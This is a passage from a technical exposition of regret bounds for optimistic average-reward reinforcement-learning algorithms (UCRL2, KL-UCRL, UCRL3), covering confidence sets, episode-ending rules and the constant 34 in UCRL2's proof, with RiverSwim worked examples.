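where next states with p̂(s′) = 0 contribute nothing. A candidate is plausible if its divergence is at most ε = C/N, for a constant C that Filippi and colleagues derive from S, A, δ and the number of steps T. (The learner has to know T in advance, which UCRL2 does not require.)

After N visits, the observed transitions are e^(−N·KL) times as likely under q as under p̂, so the set contains the distributions under which the data are not too improbable. If q gives zero probability to an observed transition, the divergence is infinite, so KL-UCRL's set excludes q. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* uses large-deviation theory to argue that sets of this shape are as tight as possible in the long run, because with n observations the probability that the estimate's divergence from the truth exceeds x falls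 roughly as e^(−nx).

The inner maximisation now has a curved boundary and no corners, but it reduces to a search for one number, ν. For values V(s′), the best distribution gives each observed next state a probability proportional to p̂(s′)/(ν − V(s′)), where ν is larger than any of the observed states' values. This raises the probabilities of valuable states and lowers the others without bringing any to zero. The right ν solves f(ν) = ε, where

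f(ν) = Σ p̂(s′) · log(ν − V(s′)) + log Σ p̂(s′)/(ν − V(s′)),

and both sums run over the observed next states. Because f is convex and decreasing, Newton's method finds the solution in a few steps. Filippi and colleagues describe the total cost as comparable to UCRL2's.

If the action has never led to the most valuable state, the routine first evaluates f at that state's value. If the result is below ε, the state receives a probability of 1 − exp(f − ε). Otherwise its probability is zero. In the three-state example, f(3) = 0.3 · log 2 + log 0.85 = 0.045, so KL-UCRL gives the third state zero probability once C/N is below 0.045. For two actions, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, C is about 37, so this happens after about 810 visits. UCRL2 would still give the state a probability of 0.42 at that point.

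KL-UCRL needs more evidence to drop a state with a larger possible reward, because that reward justifies more attempts to find a way there. If the third state were worth 6 instead of 3, f would be only 0.005, and KL-UCRL would need about 7,300 visits to drop it.

The table shows the three-state example as the sets shrink. The KL radius in each row is half the square of the L1 radius, so the KL set lies inside the L1 set.

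| L1 radius | KL radius | UCRL2's distribution | Value | KL-UCRL's distribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0, 0.50, 0.50) | 2.50 | (0.11, 0.52, 0.37) | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 1.90 | (0.21, 0.79, 0) | 1.79 |
| 0.063 | 0.002 | (0.27, 0.70, 0.03) | 1.76 | (0.27, 0.73, 0) | 1.73 |

Filippi and colleagues write that KL-UCRL eventually stops assigning probability to unobserved transitions, but this doesn't happen when an action has only ever led to one state. In that case f is zero for every ν, so it is always below ε. For example, KL-UCRL always allows some probability that swimming left in state 1 leads to state 6, up to a limit of 1 − e^(−C/N). This does little damage, because the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. After 4,000 attempts on the six-state river, where C is about 83, the limit is 0.02, compared with 0.27 for UCRL2.

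KL-UCRL remains optimistic, since it still searches its whole plausible set, but the convergence proof no longer applies. The KL set has no corners, so the extended MDP no longer reduces to one with finitely many actions, and once the planner drops unobserved transitions, the best state may no longer lead to itself. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* notes that work on such algorithms had largely overlooked the problem, although the routine rarely has trouble converging in practice. With the averaged update, a 1987 theorem by Paul Schweitzer guarantees convergence for communicating MDPs. The planning method and the type of set are thus largely separate choices, and the later algorithm by Boone and Zhang accepts L1, Bernstein or KL sets.

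### UCRL3: restricting the next states

UCRL3's intervals never exclude an unobserved next state. A planner that used the full set would therefore raise the probability of the most valuable unobserved state to its upper limit, then that of the second most valuable, and so on until the lower limits of the other states left no probability to reassign. Bourel and colleagues wanted to prevent this without making the planner too pessimistic. They could not just restrict each action to the next states already observed, because a real transition that the learner has not yet seen might be the one that leads to the reward.

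Their procedure, NOSS (near-optimistic support optimization), chooses a set of permitted next states for each pair:

1. Start with the observed next states and add the most valuable state overall.
2. Calculate the most that the remaining states could contribute to the expected value if each had the highest probability its interval allows, with a total of at most 1. Values here count from the lowest state upwards.
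3. If this is at least as large as a threshold, add the most valuable remaining state and return to the second step. Otherwise stop.

The threshold is the smaller of κ and the most that the permitted states could contribute. Here κ is 10 times the span of the values times the number of observed next states, divided by the largest visit count of any pair raised to the power 2/3. The printed pseudocode has an exponent of 3/2, but the text and the proofs use 2/3. Extended value iteration then gives all other next states probability zero.

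For example, suppose the learner has swum right from state 2 of the six-state river 1,000 times and the estimates are exact. Suppose also that the largest visit count is 3,000 and the values are the true biases, which run from 0 in state 1 to 6.31 in state 6. The observed next states are 1, 2 and 3, and NOSS adds state 6. States 4 and 5 could each have a probability of 0.05, but together they would contribute only about 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.91, so NOSS leaves them out. The table compares the planners at step 10,000.

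| Planner | Probability of state 6 | Probability of states 4 and 5 | Expected value of next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| UCRL2 | 0.53 | 0 | 4.17 |
| KL-UCRL | 0.07 | 0 | 1.60 |
| UCRL3 without NOSS | 0.05 | 0.05 each | 1.71 |
| UCRL3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.51 |

Most of the difference from UCRL2 comes from the narrower intervals. NOSS then removes about a third of the remaining overestimate. It reduces the number of impossible transitions that receive a bonus, but some remain because it always permits the most valuable state. KL-UCRL would drop state 6 here after about 8,800 visits.

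The restriction makes UCRL3 less optimistic. UCRL2's planner finds a policy whose average reward in the favourable model is at least ρ* − 1/√t whenever the true MDP is plausible. For UCRL3, Bourel and colleagues prove only that this reward is at least ρ* minus 1/√t and a further term of the size of κ. In the example that term is 0.91, more than twice the ρ* of 0.429, so the lower bound is negative and gives no useful guarantee at this stage. The largest visit count would have to reach about 325,000 before the term fell to 0.04. The example suggests that the bound is very conservative, as the planner's value of 1.51 is still well above the 1.14 computed from the estimates. The loss is tolerable over a long run because its total grows only as the cube root of T.

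The need to stay nearly optimistic also limits NOSS in a large environment. On a river with 100 states and the same visit counts, each unobserved state could still have a probability of about 0.06, so about 16 of them could together receive nearly all of the probability in the second step. For a pair in the middle of that river, NOSS would keep adding states until it had permitted more than three quarters of them, including every state upstream. It would exclude only low-value states, which an optimistic planner would have avoided anyway.

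NOSS also adds computation, because it must choose a set of next states for every state-action pair as the values change. Bourel and colleagues updated these sets only once every five iterations in their experiments, which saved time and tended to make the routine converge in fewer iterations.

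## When UCRL2 changes its policy

UCRL2 plans only at the start of an episode and then keeps its policy, even as new data come in. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the learner took action a in state s before the episode, and v(s, a) the number of times since the episode began. Before every step, the algorithm looks at the current state s and the action a that the policy prescribes there. The episode ends if

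v(s, a) ≥ max(1, N(s, a)).

This doubling rule checks only the current state, so an episode can end only in a state the learner has already visited during that episode. The learner therefore keeps the same policy for as long as it moves through states without returning to any of them.

### The first ten steps on RiverSwim

During the first steps, all actions are tied for best. Suppose the learner breaks ties by choosing the action it has tried least in its current state, and swims right if it has tried both equally often. One possible run follows.

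| Episode | Steps | What happens | Pair that ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Swims right in state 1 and stays there | Right in state 1 (once, never before) |
| 2 | 2 | Swims left in state 1 | Left in state 1 (once, never before) |
| 3 | 3–4 | Swims right to state 2, then right again but stays there | Right in state 2 (once, never before) |
| 4 | 5–6 | Swims left to state 1, then left again | Left in state 1 (once, and once before) |
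| 5 | 7–10 | Swims right twice in state 1, reaches state 2, then state 3, and stays there | Right in state 3 (once, never before) |

In the fifth episode, the learner has already doubled its count for swimming right in state 1 when it reaches state 2, but the episode continues because it is no longer in state 1. Excluding first visits to new pairs, no episode can be longer than all the earlier ones combined.

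### What a change of policy costs

Replanning at every step would use the newest data, but it can greatly increase regret. In an example with two states, X and Y, staying in either gives a reward of 0.5, moving between them gives none, and the learner is unsure only about the two rewards for staying. It has stayed equally often in both and estimated both rewards correctly. If it now stays in X once more, its confidence radius for X becomes slightly smaller than for Y, so the most favourable model has a slightly higher reward in Y. A single move does not affect the long-run average, so the best plan in that model is to go to Y and stay there. After two stays in Y, X looks better again.

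A learner that computes an exact new plan at every step therefore spends every third step moving and earns 0.33 per step instead of 0.5. If the two states are ten moves apart, it earns only 0.08. (This example assumes a more exact planner than UCRL2's, which allows an error of 1/√t and would miss such a small difference.) With the doubling rule, the learner would stay in Y until it had doubled its visits there, and would make at most about 40 trips over a million steps.

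In their regret analysis, Jaksch and colleagues allow a loss of up to the diameter D for each change of policy. The planner's values measure how good each state is as a starting point. When the learner moves to a worse state within an episode, it recovers the loss when it moves back, so only the difference in value between the episode's first and last states counts, and this is at most D. A new policy comes with new values, and the learner may start it in a bad state. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) describes a similar drawback in environments whose losses change over time, where a learner that switches policy must wait for the new policy's results, and the paper's method relies on switching rarely.

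Episodes of a fixed length H would not solve the problem, as Osband and Van Roy explained in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016). If H is too short for the optimal policy to show its long-run reward, the learner may never learn that policy. Regular changes may also lose a fixed amount of reward per step indefinitely. On the six-state river with H = 100, a loss of up to 14.72 per change is up to 0.15 per step, about a third of the best policy's reward per step. Under the doubling rule, episodes get longer and the number of changes grows only logarithmically.

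### Counting the episodes

To bound the number of episodes, Jaksch and colleagues count how often each state-action pair can double. After its first visit, a pair has a count of 1. Each time it ends an episode by doubling, the count becomes at least twice as large, so after K such episodes it is at least 2^K. The pair may also have ended one episode at its first visit, and the latest episode may still be running. If m is the number of episodes in T steps, then

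m ≤ 1 + SA + Σ K(s, a),

where the sum runs over all SA pairs. The visits to all pairs add up to T, and an unvisited pair has K = 0, so

T ≥ Σ (2^K(s, a) − 1).

Because 2^K is convex, a given total number of doublings takes the fewest steps when every pair doubles equally often. The total is therefore at most SA · log₂(T/(SA) + 1). For T ≥ SA, this gives

m ≤ 1 + SA + SA · log₂(T/(SA) + 1) ≤ SA · log₂(8T/(SA)).

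For the six-state river and a million steps, the final expression is 12 · log₂(666,667), or about 232 episodes. The middle expression gives 209. Running ten times as long adds about 40 episodes to the bound. The loss per change is at most 14.72 units of reward, so the total loss from 232 changes is at most about 3,400 units, or 0.003 per step. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same logarithmic count for each pair, but lists the best constant for the loss from episode boundaries as an open question.

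### The price of long episodes

The doubling rule also limits how out of date a policy's confidence radii can become. A state-action pair's count at most doubles during an episode, so the radius the planner used is at most about √2 times as wide as the latest count would make it. That is enough for the overall regret bound, but the number of steps between policy updates can grow without limit.

Suppose the learner has already swum left 4,000 times in state 1 and, late in the run, switches to a policy of always swimming left. Once it is back in state 1, it swims left another 4,000 times before it replans. Each of these steps loses about 0.38 compared with the best policy, about 1,500 in total, even if replanning after a few dozen steps would have sent the learner back upstream.

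A similar trade-off appears with discounted rewards. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) balances the number of policy switches against the age of the policy in use, and argues that schedules with exponentially growing phases switch too rarely to achieve the best possible regret in this setting.

*The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2023) introduced a measure of this problem, the *regret of exploration*. A learner sometimes switches from a policy that is optimal from its current state to one that may take suboptimal actions. The regret of exploration over T steps is the expected regret during the T steps after such a switch, in the worst case among switches arbitrarily late in the run. Ordinary regret bounds do not limit it, because they allow bad periods to become longer if they also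 become rarer.

In the 2025 paper *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Gaujal prove that the doubling rule makes this regret grow in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. The result covers UCRL2, KL-UCRL, UCRL2B and UCRL3, with small adjustments for some algorithms. It applies to MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to every state and in which a learner with sublinear regret has to keep exploring forever. This happens because each time the learner returns to a bad action, it may have to take that action as many times as in all earlier attempts combined. Exploration episodes therefore eventually last longer than any fixed window of T steps.

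### The Vanishing Multiplicative rule

Boone and Gaujal's remedy changes only when an episode ends. Under their Vanishing Multiplicative rule, an episode that began at step t_k ends when the learner is in a state s whose prescribed action a satisfies

N_t(s, a) > (1 + f(t_k)) · max(1, N(s, a)).

N_t(s, a) is the number of visits up to the current step t, and f is a function that shrinks towards zero. A constant f = 1 would give essentially the doubling rule. Their experiments included f(t) = √(log t / t), which is about 0.0037 at step one million. The two rules compare as follows for an episode that starts at that step.

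| Earlier visits to a pair | Further visits under doubling | Further visits under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,487 |

The new rule cuts bad episodes short because visits to bad actions grow more slowly than visits to good ones. Under conditions described below, Boone and Gaujal prove that KL-UCRL's visits to the pairs that optimal policies keep using grow in proportion to t, while visits to all other pairs grow at most in proportion to log t. If f shrinks faster than 1/log t, the permitted increase for a rarely used pair eventually falls below one visit, so the learner replans almost as soon as it takes a bad action.

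This helps only if a few more visits make the bad action look worse. Boone and Gaujal explain why they do, using the example of a bandit arm rated by its average payout plus a bonus of σ√(log t / n), where t is the current step and n is the number of times the arm has been played. More plays reduce the bonus but also move the average up or down at random. At step one million, an arm with 100 plays needs about 29 more before the fall in its bonus exceeds the typical random movement. An arm with 400,000 plays needs about 116,000 more. So the rating of a rarely tried action soon falls when the learner tries it, while the rating of a familiar action mostly fluctuates.

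With this rule, and with f shrinking faster than 1/log t, KL-UCRL's regret of exploration grows only as log T. Its total regret in a fixed MDP grows at most as log T · log log T, slightly faster than the logarithmic rate under doubling. Both results assume that the learner must keep exploring, and they exclude MDPs where a tiny change in the rewards would change which actions are optimal. The learner must also know in advance which states each action can lead to, unless every action can lead to every state, which is not the case in RiverSwim.

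More frequent replanning makes the worst-case guarantee harder to maintain. Boone and Gaujal state that the regret remains of order DS√(AT log T), as under doubling, if f shrinks no faster than 1/√t. Their bound on the number of episodes is approximately

SA · log(2T/(SA)) / log(1 + f(T)).

For the six-state river after a million steps, with f(t) = √(log t / t), this is about 39,000 episodes instead of 232. Allowing a loss of D per episode gives a total of more than 570,000 units, which exceeds the 429,000 the best policy would earn. For this f, the switching term in their proof also exceeds the stated order by a factor of √A. The actual loss can be much lower because replanning may return the same policy, but the proof does not use this.

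### Experiments with the new rule

Boone and Gaujal tested UCRL2, UCRL2B and KL-UCRL with both rules on a randomly chosen environment with five states and two actions, in which every policy reaches every state. Over 256 runs of 50,000 steps, all three had lower average regret with the new rule. In the individual runs they plotted, the periods of bad play were also much shorter, although some long ones remained. Those long periods are consistent with the theorem, which limits only the expected regret after an exploration time.

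In 5,000 runs on a small environment, the new rule lowered KL-UCRL's average regret after 5,000 steps only slightly, but it shifted the whole distribution towards lower regret. For UCRL2 and UCRL2B, it also made regret vary noticeably less between runs.

To estimate the regret of exploration, they ran the algorithms for a million steps on a three-state RiverSwim and recorded the worst regret in windows of up to 1,000 steps after late exploration times (from step 100,000 according to the text, but 250,000 according to the graph's label). For all three algorithms, the regret grew in proportion to the window's length under doubling and more slowly under the new rule, even though the theorem about doubling does not strictly apply to RiverSwim, where some policies do not visit every state. However, all these environments are very small, and the gain in average regret is modest compared with the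 improvement after late exploration times.

The new rule also needs much less computation than the performance test, Boone and Gaujal's earlier solution from 2023. That test ends an episode when the current policy's optimistic average reward falls clearly below the best available one. In its basic form, it requires extended value iteration at every step, and they proved its logarithmic regret of exploration only for deterministic transitions. In *The Sliding Regret* (2024), Boone and Gaujal reported that the two methods behaved similarly on a ten-state RiverSwim over 200,000 steps, but the new rule ran ten times faster.

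Doubling remains common in newer algorithms. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) uses it to keep the number of episodes logarithmic. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) uses a doubling schedule to interrupt a policy within an episode of fixed maximum length. It counts the resulting loss separately as a stopping cost.

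Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, instead schedules exploration explicitly. His algorithm estimates how to gather the information it needs while losing the least reward. When it appears to need no more data, it follows the policy that looks best. It also keeps testing the actions that optimal policies use. In any communicating MDP, its expected regret approaches the smallest possible multiple of log T, but this result holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how long the learner needs to get there.

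## The regret bound and its proof

UCRL2's own guarantee applies to runs of any length. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, in any MDP with a finite diameter D and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2 satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1:

Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) ).

UCRL2 takes S, A and a chosen δ as inputs, but it needs neither D nor T. The diameter appears only in the proof, so the guarantee is better when D is small. Several later algorithms with smaller bounds lack this advantage. For example, REGAL and EBF need prior knowledge of the bias span, according to a comparison in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026).

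The failure probability δ covers all values of T together, so checking the regret repeatedly does not weaken the guarantee. If T is known in advance, setting δ to 1/T also turns the theorem into a bound on expected regret, as *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* explains. The guarantee then fails with probability at most 1/T. Regret can never exceed T, so failures add at most 1 to the expected regret, and the bound becomes 34 · DS√(2AT log T) + 1, or about 48 · DS√(AT log T) + 1.

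Regret can never exceed T, so the theorem is informative only when T is larger than 34² · D²S²A · log(T/δ).

The proof uses the planner's optimism. At the start of each episode, the planner predicts an average reward at least about as high as ρ*, so the learner's regret is at most about the amount by which its rewards fall short of that prediction. Jaksch and colleagues separately bound the parts of this shortfall that come from model errors, chance and changes of policy.

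### Splitting the regret into episodes

Rewards are random, so the learner may collect less than the actions it took would earn on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, this shortfall over T steps is at most

√( (5/8) · T · log(8T/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ/(12T^(5/4)). The rest of the proof can then work with mean rewards. Let v(s, a) be the number of times the learner takes action a in state s during episode k. The regret of that episode is

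Δ_k = Σ v(s, a) · (ρ* − r(s, a)),

and the total regret is at most the sum of all the Δ_k plus the allowance for noise.

Jaksch and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality with the visit counts held fixed, which is not quite rigorous because the counts depend on earlier rewards. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) points out that proofs of this type implicitly rely on the endless sequence of independent draws described earlier for the confidence radii. Fruit and colleagues instead use a martingale, a running total whose expected change at the next step is zero, whatever has happened so far. The running total of the differences between rewards and their means is a martingale, and Hoeffding's inequality has a version for martingales. Since each reward lies in an interval of width 1, that version gives the same allowance as above.

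### When the plausible set misses the true MDP

The optimism argument works only if the true MDP is in the plausible set, so the proof must separately bound the regret from episodes in which it is not. Apart from first visits to new state-action pairs, an episode is never longer than all earlier episodes combined, so an episode that starts at step t adds at most t to the regret.

Even if the plausible set misses the true MDP at every step up to T^(1/4), these failures add at most √T to the regret. The probability of any failure at later steps is at most the sum of δ/(15t⁶) over t > T^(1/4), which is less than δ/(12T^(5/4)). So with probability at least 1 − δ/(12T^(5/4)), all failures together add at most √T to the regret.

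UCRL2 uses a failure probability that shrinks as 1/t⁶ so that the total over all T is finite. The sum of 1/t⁶ from t = T^(1/4) onwards is of order T^(−5/4), which converges when summed over T. With 1/t⁵, the sum would be of order 1/T, which diverges when summed over T.

A shorter argument would avoid the √T term. The permitted failure probabilities sum to less than 0.07δ over all steps, so with probability at least 1 − 0.07δ the true MDP is always plausible and failures add no regret. Jaksch and colleagues use essentially this argument in their proof of the logarithmic bound described below.

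### Replacing ρ* by the optimistic average reward

From here on, the true MDP is in the plausible set. Let ρ̃_k be the average reward of the chosen policy in the optimistic model of episode k, and t_k the step at which the episode starts. The planner stops within 1/√t_k of the best average reward that any plausible model offers. The true MDP is one of those models, so

ρ̃_k ≥ ρ* − 1/√t_k.

Substituting this into the regret of the episode gives

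Δ_k ≤ Σ v(s, a) · (ρ̃_k − r(s, a)) + Σ v(s, a)/√t_k.

The right-hand side contains neither ρ* nor the optimal policy, so the proof only has to show that the learner's policy earns roughly what the model predicted for it, not that the learner has found the best policy.

No such inequality holds for a planner that relies on the estimates alone. A swimmer stuck at the bottom of RiverSwim earns exactly the 0.05 per step that its model predicts, yet its regret keeps growing.

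### The values differ by at most D

The next step expresses the prediction error through the values u(s) that extended value iteration has computed when it stops. At that point, another iteration would raise every value by ρ̃_k, to within 1/√t_k. Writing r̃ and p̃ for the optimistic rewards and transition probabilities, this means that for the action a that the policy chooses in state s,

ρ̃_k − r̃(s, a) ≤ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) · u(s′) − u(s) + 1/√t_k.

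If the optimistic reward for a step is below the predicted average, the next state's expected value under the model must be higher than the current state's value. Swimming upstream is an example.

How large can such differences in value be? Recall that u(s) is the highest expected total reward that a fixed number i of steps can bring from state s in the extended MDP, where the planner chooses plausible transitions along with actions. The earlier argument that the span cannot exceed the diameter carries over to these values. The trip from a state x to a more valuable state y still takes at most D steps on average, because the true MDP is plausible and the planner can always choose its transitions. A learner who then follows the i-step plan for y misses only its last steps, so x is worth at least u(y) − D. Hence

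max u(s) − min u(s) ≤ D.

The argument uses the diameter D of the true MDP, although the values come from the optimistic model. The learner's uncertainty can make the difference in values between states smaller, since the planner may choose faster transitions than the real ones, but it cannot make that difference larger than D. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* includes a short proof of the matching result for the bias to which extended value iteration converges, and that proof isn't limited to L1 confidence sets.

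The diameter enters the regret bound only through this step, and the argument can be refined. The traveller from x to y loses a full unit per step only if the trip pays nothing and the plan would have paid the maximum. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) therefore counts 1 minus the reward for each step of the trip. The largest such cost over all pairs of states, using the cheapest policy for each trip, is called κ. UCRL2's regret is then at most

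34 · max(1, κ) · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) ),

with no change to the algorithm. If every step paid at least 0.9, κ would be at most a tenth of D. On RiverSwim, κ equals D, because the long trip upstream pays nothing.

### Model error and luck

Adding a constant to every u(s) changes nothing in the inequality above, since probabilities sum to 1. Jaksch and colleagues subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. The resulting values w(s) lie between −D/2 and D/2. (In their conference version, they subtracted the lowest value instead, so w could be as large as D and the bound on the model error was twice as large.)

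The predicted rise in value at each step then splits into two parts:

Σ p̃(s′) · w(s′) − w(s) = Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′)) · w(s′) + [ Σ p(s′) · w(s′) − w(s) ].

The sum containing p̃ − p is the *model error*, the part of the rise that comes from the model's wrong transition probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the expected rise under the real transition probabilities.

To bound the model error, the proof multiplies the L1 distance between p̃ and p by the largest possible size of w, which is D/2. Both p̃ and p lie within the confidence radius of the estimate, so they are at most two radii apart. The model error per step is therefore at most D times the radius, or

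D · √( 14 · S · log(2At_k/δ) / max(1, N(s, a)) ),

where N(s, a) is the number of visits before the episode. The factor √S in the radius, which comes from allowing for every set of next states, enters the regret bound here.

The real expected rise is harmless over a long episode. At each step it equals the rise that actually occurs plus a chance deviation. The actual rises cancel except for the difference between the values of the last and first states, which is at most D. This is the cost of up to D per change of policy, and with at most SA · log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes it adds up to

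D · SA · log₂(8T/(SA)).

The chance deviations have an average of zero whatever happened before, so they form a martingale. Each is at most D in size. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, their sum over all T steps is at most

D · √( (5/2) · T · log(8T/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ/(12T^(5/4)).

RiverSwim illustrates both effects. Suppose the model is exact, so that w equals the true bias up to a constant. A swimmer in state 3 who swims right can expect the value to rise by 0.43. If the swimmer moves up, the new value is 0.99 higher than expected. If the swimmer stays, it is 0.43 lower, and after a slip back it is 1.76 lower. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, these deviations average to zero. Over the whole trip up the river, the swimmer gives up 6.31 units of reward on average, and the value rises by the same amount, which is the span. This is why the proof counts only the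 change in value between the start and end of an episode.

### Adding up the confidence radii

It remains to sum the model error over all visits. Each visit in an episode contributes in proportion to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) stays the same throughout the episode. The sum would be too large if a single episode could contain many visits to a pair with a small N(s, a), but the doubling rule prevents this. For each pair,

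Σ_k v_k(s, a) / √max(1, N_k(s, a)) ≤ (√2 + 1) · √N_T(s, a),

where N_T(s, a) is the total number of visits in T steps.

Jaksch and colleagues prove this by induction. Suppose the sum is at most c√N after N visits, and that the next episode adds v visits, where v is at most N. The sum is now at most c√N + v/√N. The square of this is

c²N + 2cv + v²/N ≤ c²N + (2c + 1)v.

If c² = 2c + 1, the right-hand side is c²(N + v), so the new sum is at most c√(N + v). The positive solution is c = √2 + 1, or about 2.41. If the learner replanned after every visit, the corresponding constant would be about 2. Keeping the policy fixed for long episodes therefore raises this part of the bound by no more than about 21 per cent.

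The last step is to add up √N_T(s, a) over all state-action pairs. The visits sum to T, and the square root is concave, so the total is largest when the learner visits every pair equally often. There are SA pairs with T/(SA) visits each, which gives

Σ √N_T(s, a) ≤ √(SAT).

This produces the factor √(SA). The total is smaller for a learner that spends nearly all its time on a few state-action pairs, because the radii for those pairs shrink quickly.

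The model error over the whole run is then at most

(√2 + 1) · D · √( 14 · S · log(2AT/δ) ) · √(SAT).

The factor D comes from the range of the values, √S from the radius of the confidence set for the transition probabilities, and √(SA) from the spread of visits over all state-action pairs. Their product is DS√A.

### Where the constant 34 comes from

The confidence radii for the rewards contribute a sum of the same form as the model error, but without the factor D√S. The planner's tolerance of 1/√t_k appears twice, once in the estimate of ρ* and once in the values. Jaksch and colleagues add all the terms and divide by DS√(AT log(T/δ)) to obtain the final constant. The table lists each contribution separately.

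| Source of regret | Bound over T steps | Contribution to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the rewards | √( (5/8) · T log(8T/δ) ) | 0.8 |
| Plausible set misses the true MDP | √T | 0.7 |
| Planner's tolerance | 2(√2 + 1) · √(SAT) | 4.8 |
| Reward radii | (√2 + 1) · √(14 log(2SAT/δ)) · √(SAT) | 12.8 |
| Model error | (√2 + 1) · D√(14S log(2AT/δ)) · √(SAT) | 12.8 |
| Luck with the next state | D · √( (5/2) · T log(8T/δ) ) | 1.6 |
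| Changes of policy | D · SA · log₂(8T/(SA)) | 0.06 |

The contributions add up to 33.5, which Jaksch and colleagues round up to 34. For a given T, the three probabilistic steps fail with total probability at most δ/(4T^(5/4)). Summed over all T ≥ 2, this comes to about 0.9δ, which completes the proof.

The constant overstates the smaller terms. To simplify the result, Jaksch and colleagues replace the reward term with a second copy of the model error. On the six-state river, where D√S is 36, the real reward term is about a thirty-sixth of the model error, and the luck term is about a forty-eighth of it after a million steps. With the terms kept separate, the same proof gives a constant of about 9.5 for this river as T becomes very large.

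Most of the remaining slack is in the bound on the model error. The bound assumes that the model moves probability from a state with value −D/2 to one with value D/2, even if the learner is far from both. It also does not account for the limit on a single step's regret. In the earlier example of 4,000 attempts to swim left in state 1 by step 10,000, the radius is 0.53 and the proof allows for a model error of 7.9 per step. The real regret of a step, measured by its mean reward, cannot exceed ρ*, which is 0.429.

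Fruit and colleagues tighten this step in their analysis of UCRL2B. They multiply the error in each transition probability by the value of that next state, measured from the average for the current state instead of from one midpoint for the whole environment. The resulting bound depends mainly on how much the value of the next state varies. For swimming right from state 3, the standard deviation under the true bias is 0.78, while D/2 is 7.36. Together with a martingale inequality that takes the variance into account, this change reduces the factor D in the main term to √D. It requires Bernstein intervals, so it does not directly improve the bound for UCRL2.

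### How long until the average regret is small

Dividing the theorem by T gives a bound on the average regret per step. Jaksch and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average is at most ε for every

T ≥ 4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · log( 34DSA/(δε) ).

The derivation uses α = 34²D²S²A/ε². The theorem guarantees average regret below ε once T > α · log(T/δ). T appears on both sides of this condition, but T = 2α · log(α/δ) always satisfies it. The published expression is slightly larger than this value and has a simpler form.

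Apart from the logarithm, the number of steps grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for E³ and R-Max. It also grows with the square of both D and S, so doubling either one roughly quadruples it. Even for a tiny environment with two states, two actions and a diameter of 2, the formula gives about 161 million steps at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Solving the condition T > α · log(T/δ) numerically lowers this to about 78 million.

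The result is about the average over the whole run. It does not imply that the policy in use at a given moment is within ε of optimal, since a long period of good play can offset a later bad episode.

### A logarithmic bound when the best policy is clearly better

The square-root bound holds however close the second-best policy is to the best one. If there is a clear gap between their average rewards, UCRL2 eventually loses little further reward, and Jaksch and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows only as log T. This gap, g, is the difference between ρ* and the highest average reward below ρ* that any policy achieves from any starting state.

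They start by counting steps in bad episodes. An episode is ε-bad if its average regret per step is more than ε. Let L be the total number of steps in such episodes. The earlier proof also works if one adds up only these episodes, with L in place of T outside the logarithm. (Because L is itself random, Jaksch and colleagues replace the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality by one due to Freedman.) The regret in ε-bad episodes is thus at most 34 · DS√(LA log(T/δ)). By definition it is also more than εL. The two can hold together only if

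L ≤ 34² · D²S²A · log(T/δ) / ε².

Substituting this limit for L bounds the regret in bad episodes, and the other episodes cost at most ε per step. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, therefore,

Regret(T) ≤ 34² · D²S²A · log(T/δ) / ε + εT.

For the expected regret, they set ε to g/2 and δ to 1/(3T). A suboptimal policy loses at least g per step in the long run, so any sufficiently long episode with such a policy is likely to count as bad. Short episodes need a separate allowance. For each policy π, let T_π be the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within g/2 of its long-run value. Let M(s, a) be the largest T_π among the policies that choose action a in state s. The theorem states that the expected regret is less than

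34² · D²S²A · log(T) / g + 1 + Σ M(s, a) · ⌈1 + log₂ M(s, a)⌉,

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each time an episode ends because the visits to a pair have doubled, the next such episode must contain at least twice as many visits to it. After at most ⌈1 + log₂ M(s, a)⌉ of them, the episodes are longer than M(s, a). Until then, each can cost up to M(s, a).

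The printed constant appears to be too small. Setting ε = g/2 in the proof gives 2 · 34², and setting δ = 1/(3T) turns log(T/δ) into log(3T²), which is slightly more than 2 log T. The constant should therefore be about 4 · 34², but the rate is still logarithmic.

The additive constant, which the conference version did not include, can be very large. On RiverSwim, the second-best average reward is 0.05, so g is 0.379. One policy swims left in state 1 and right everywhere else. From the top of the river, it behaves like the optimal policy until a long run of slips carries the swimmer down to state 1, which takes about 16,300 steps on average. Its average reward therefore takes about 26,000 steps to come within g/2 of 0.05. This policy determines M(s, a) for half of the twelve state-action pairs, and the additive constant comes to about 2.6 million.

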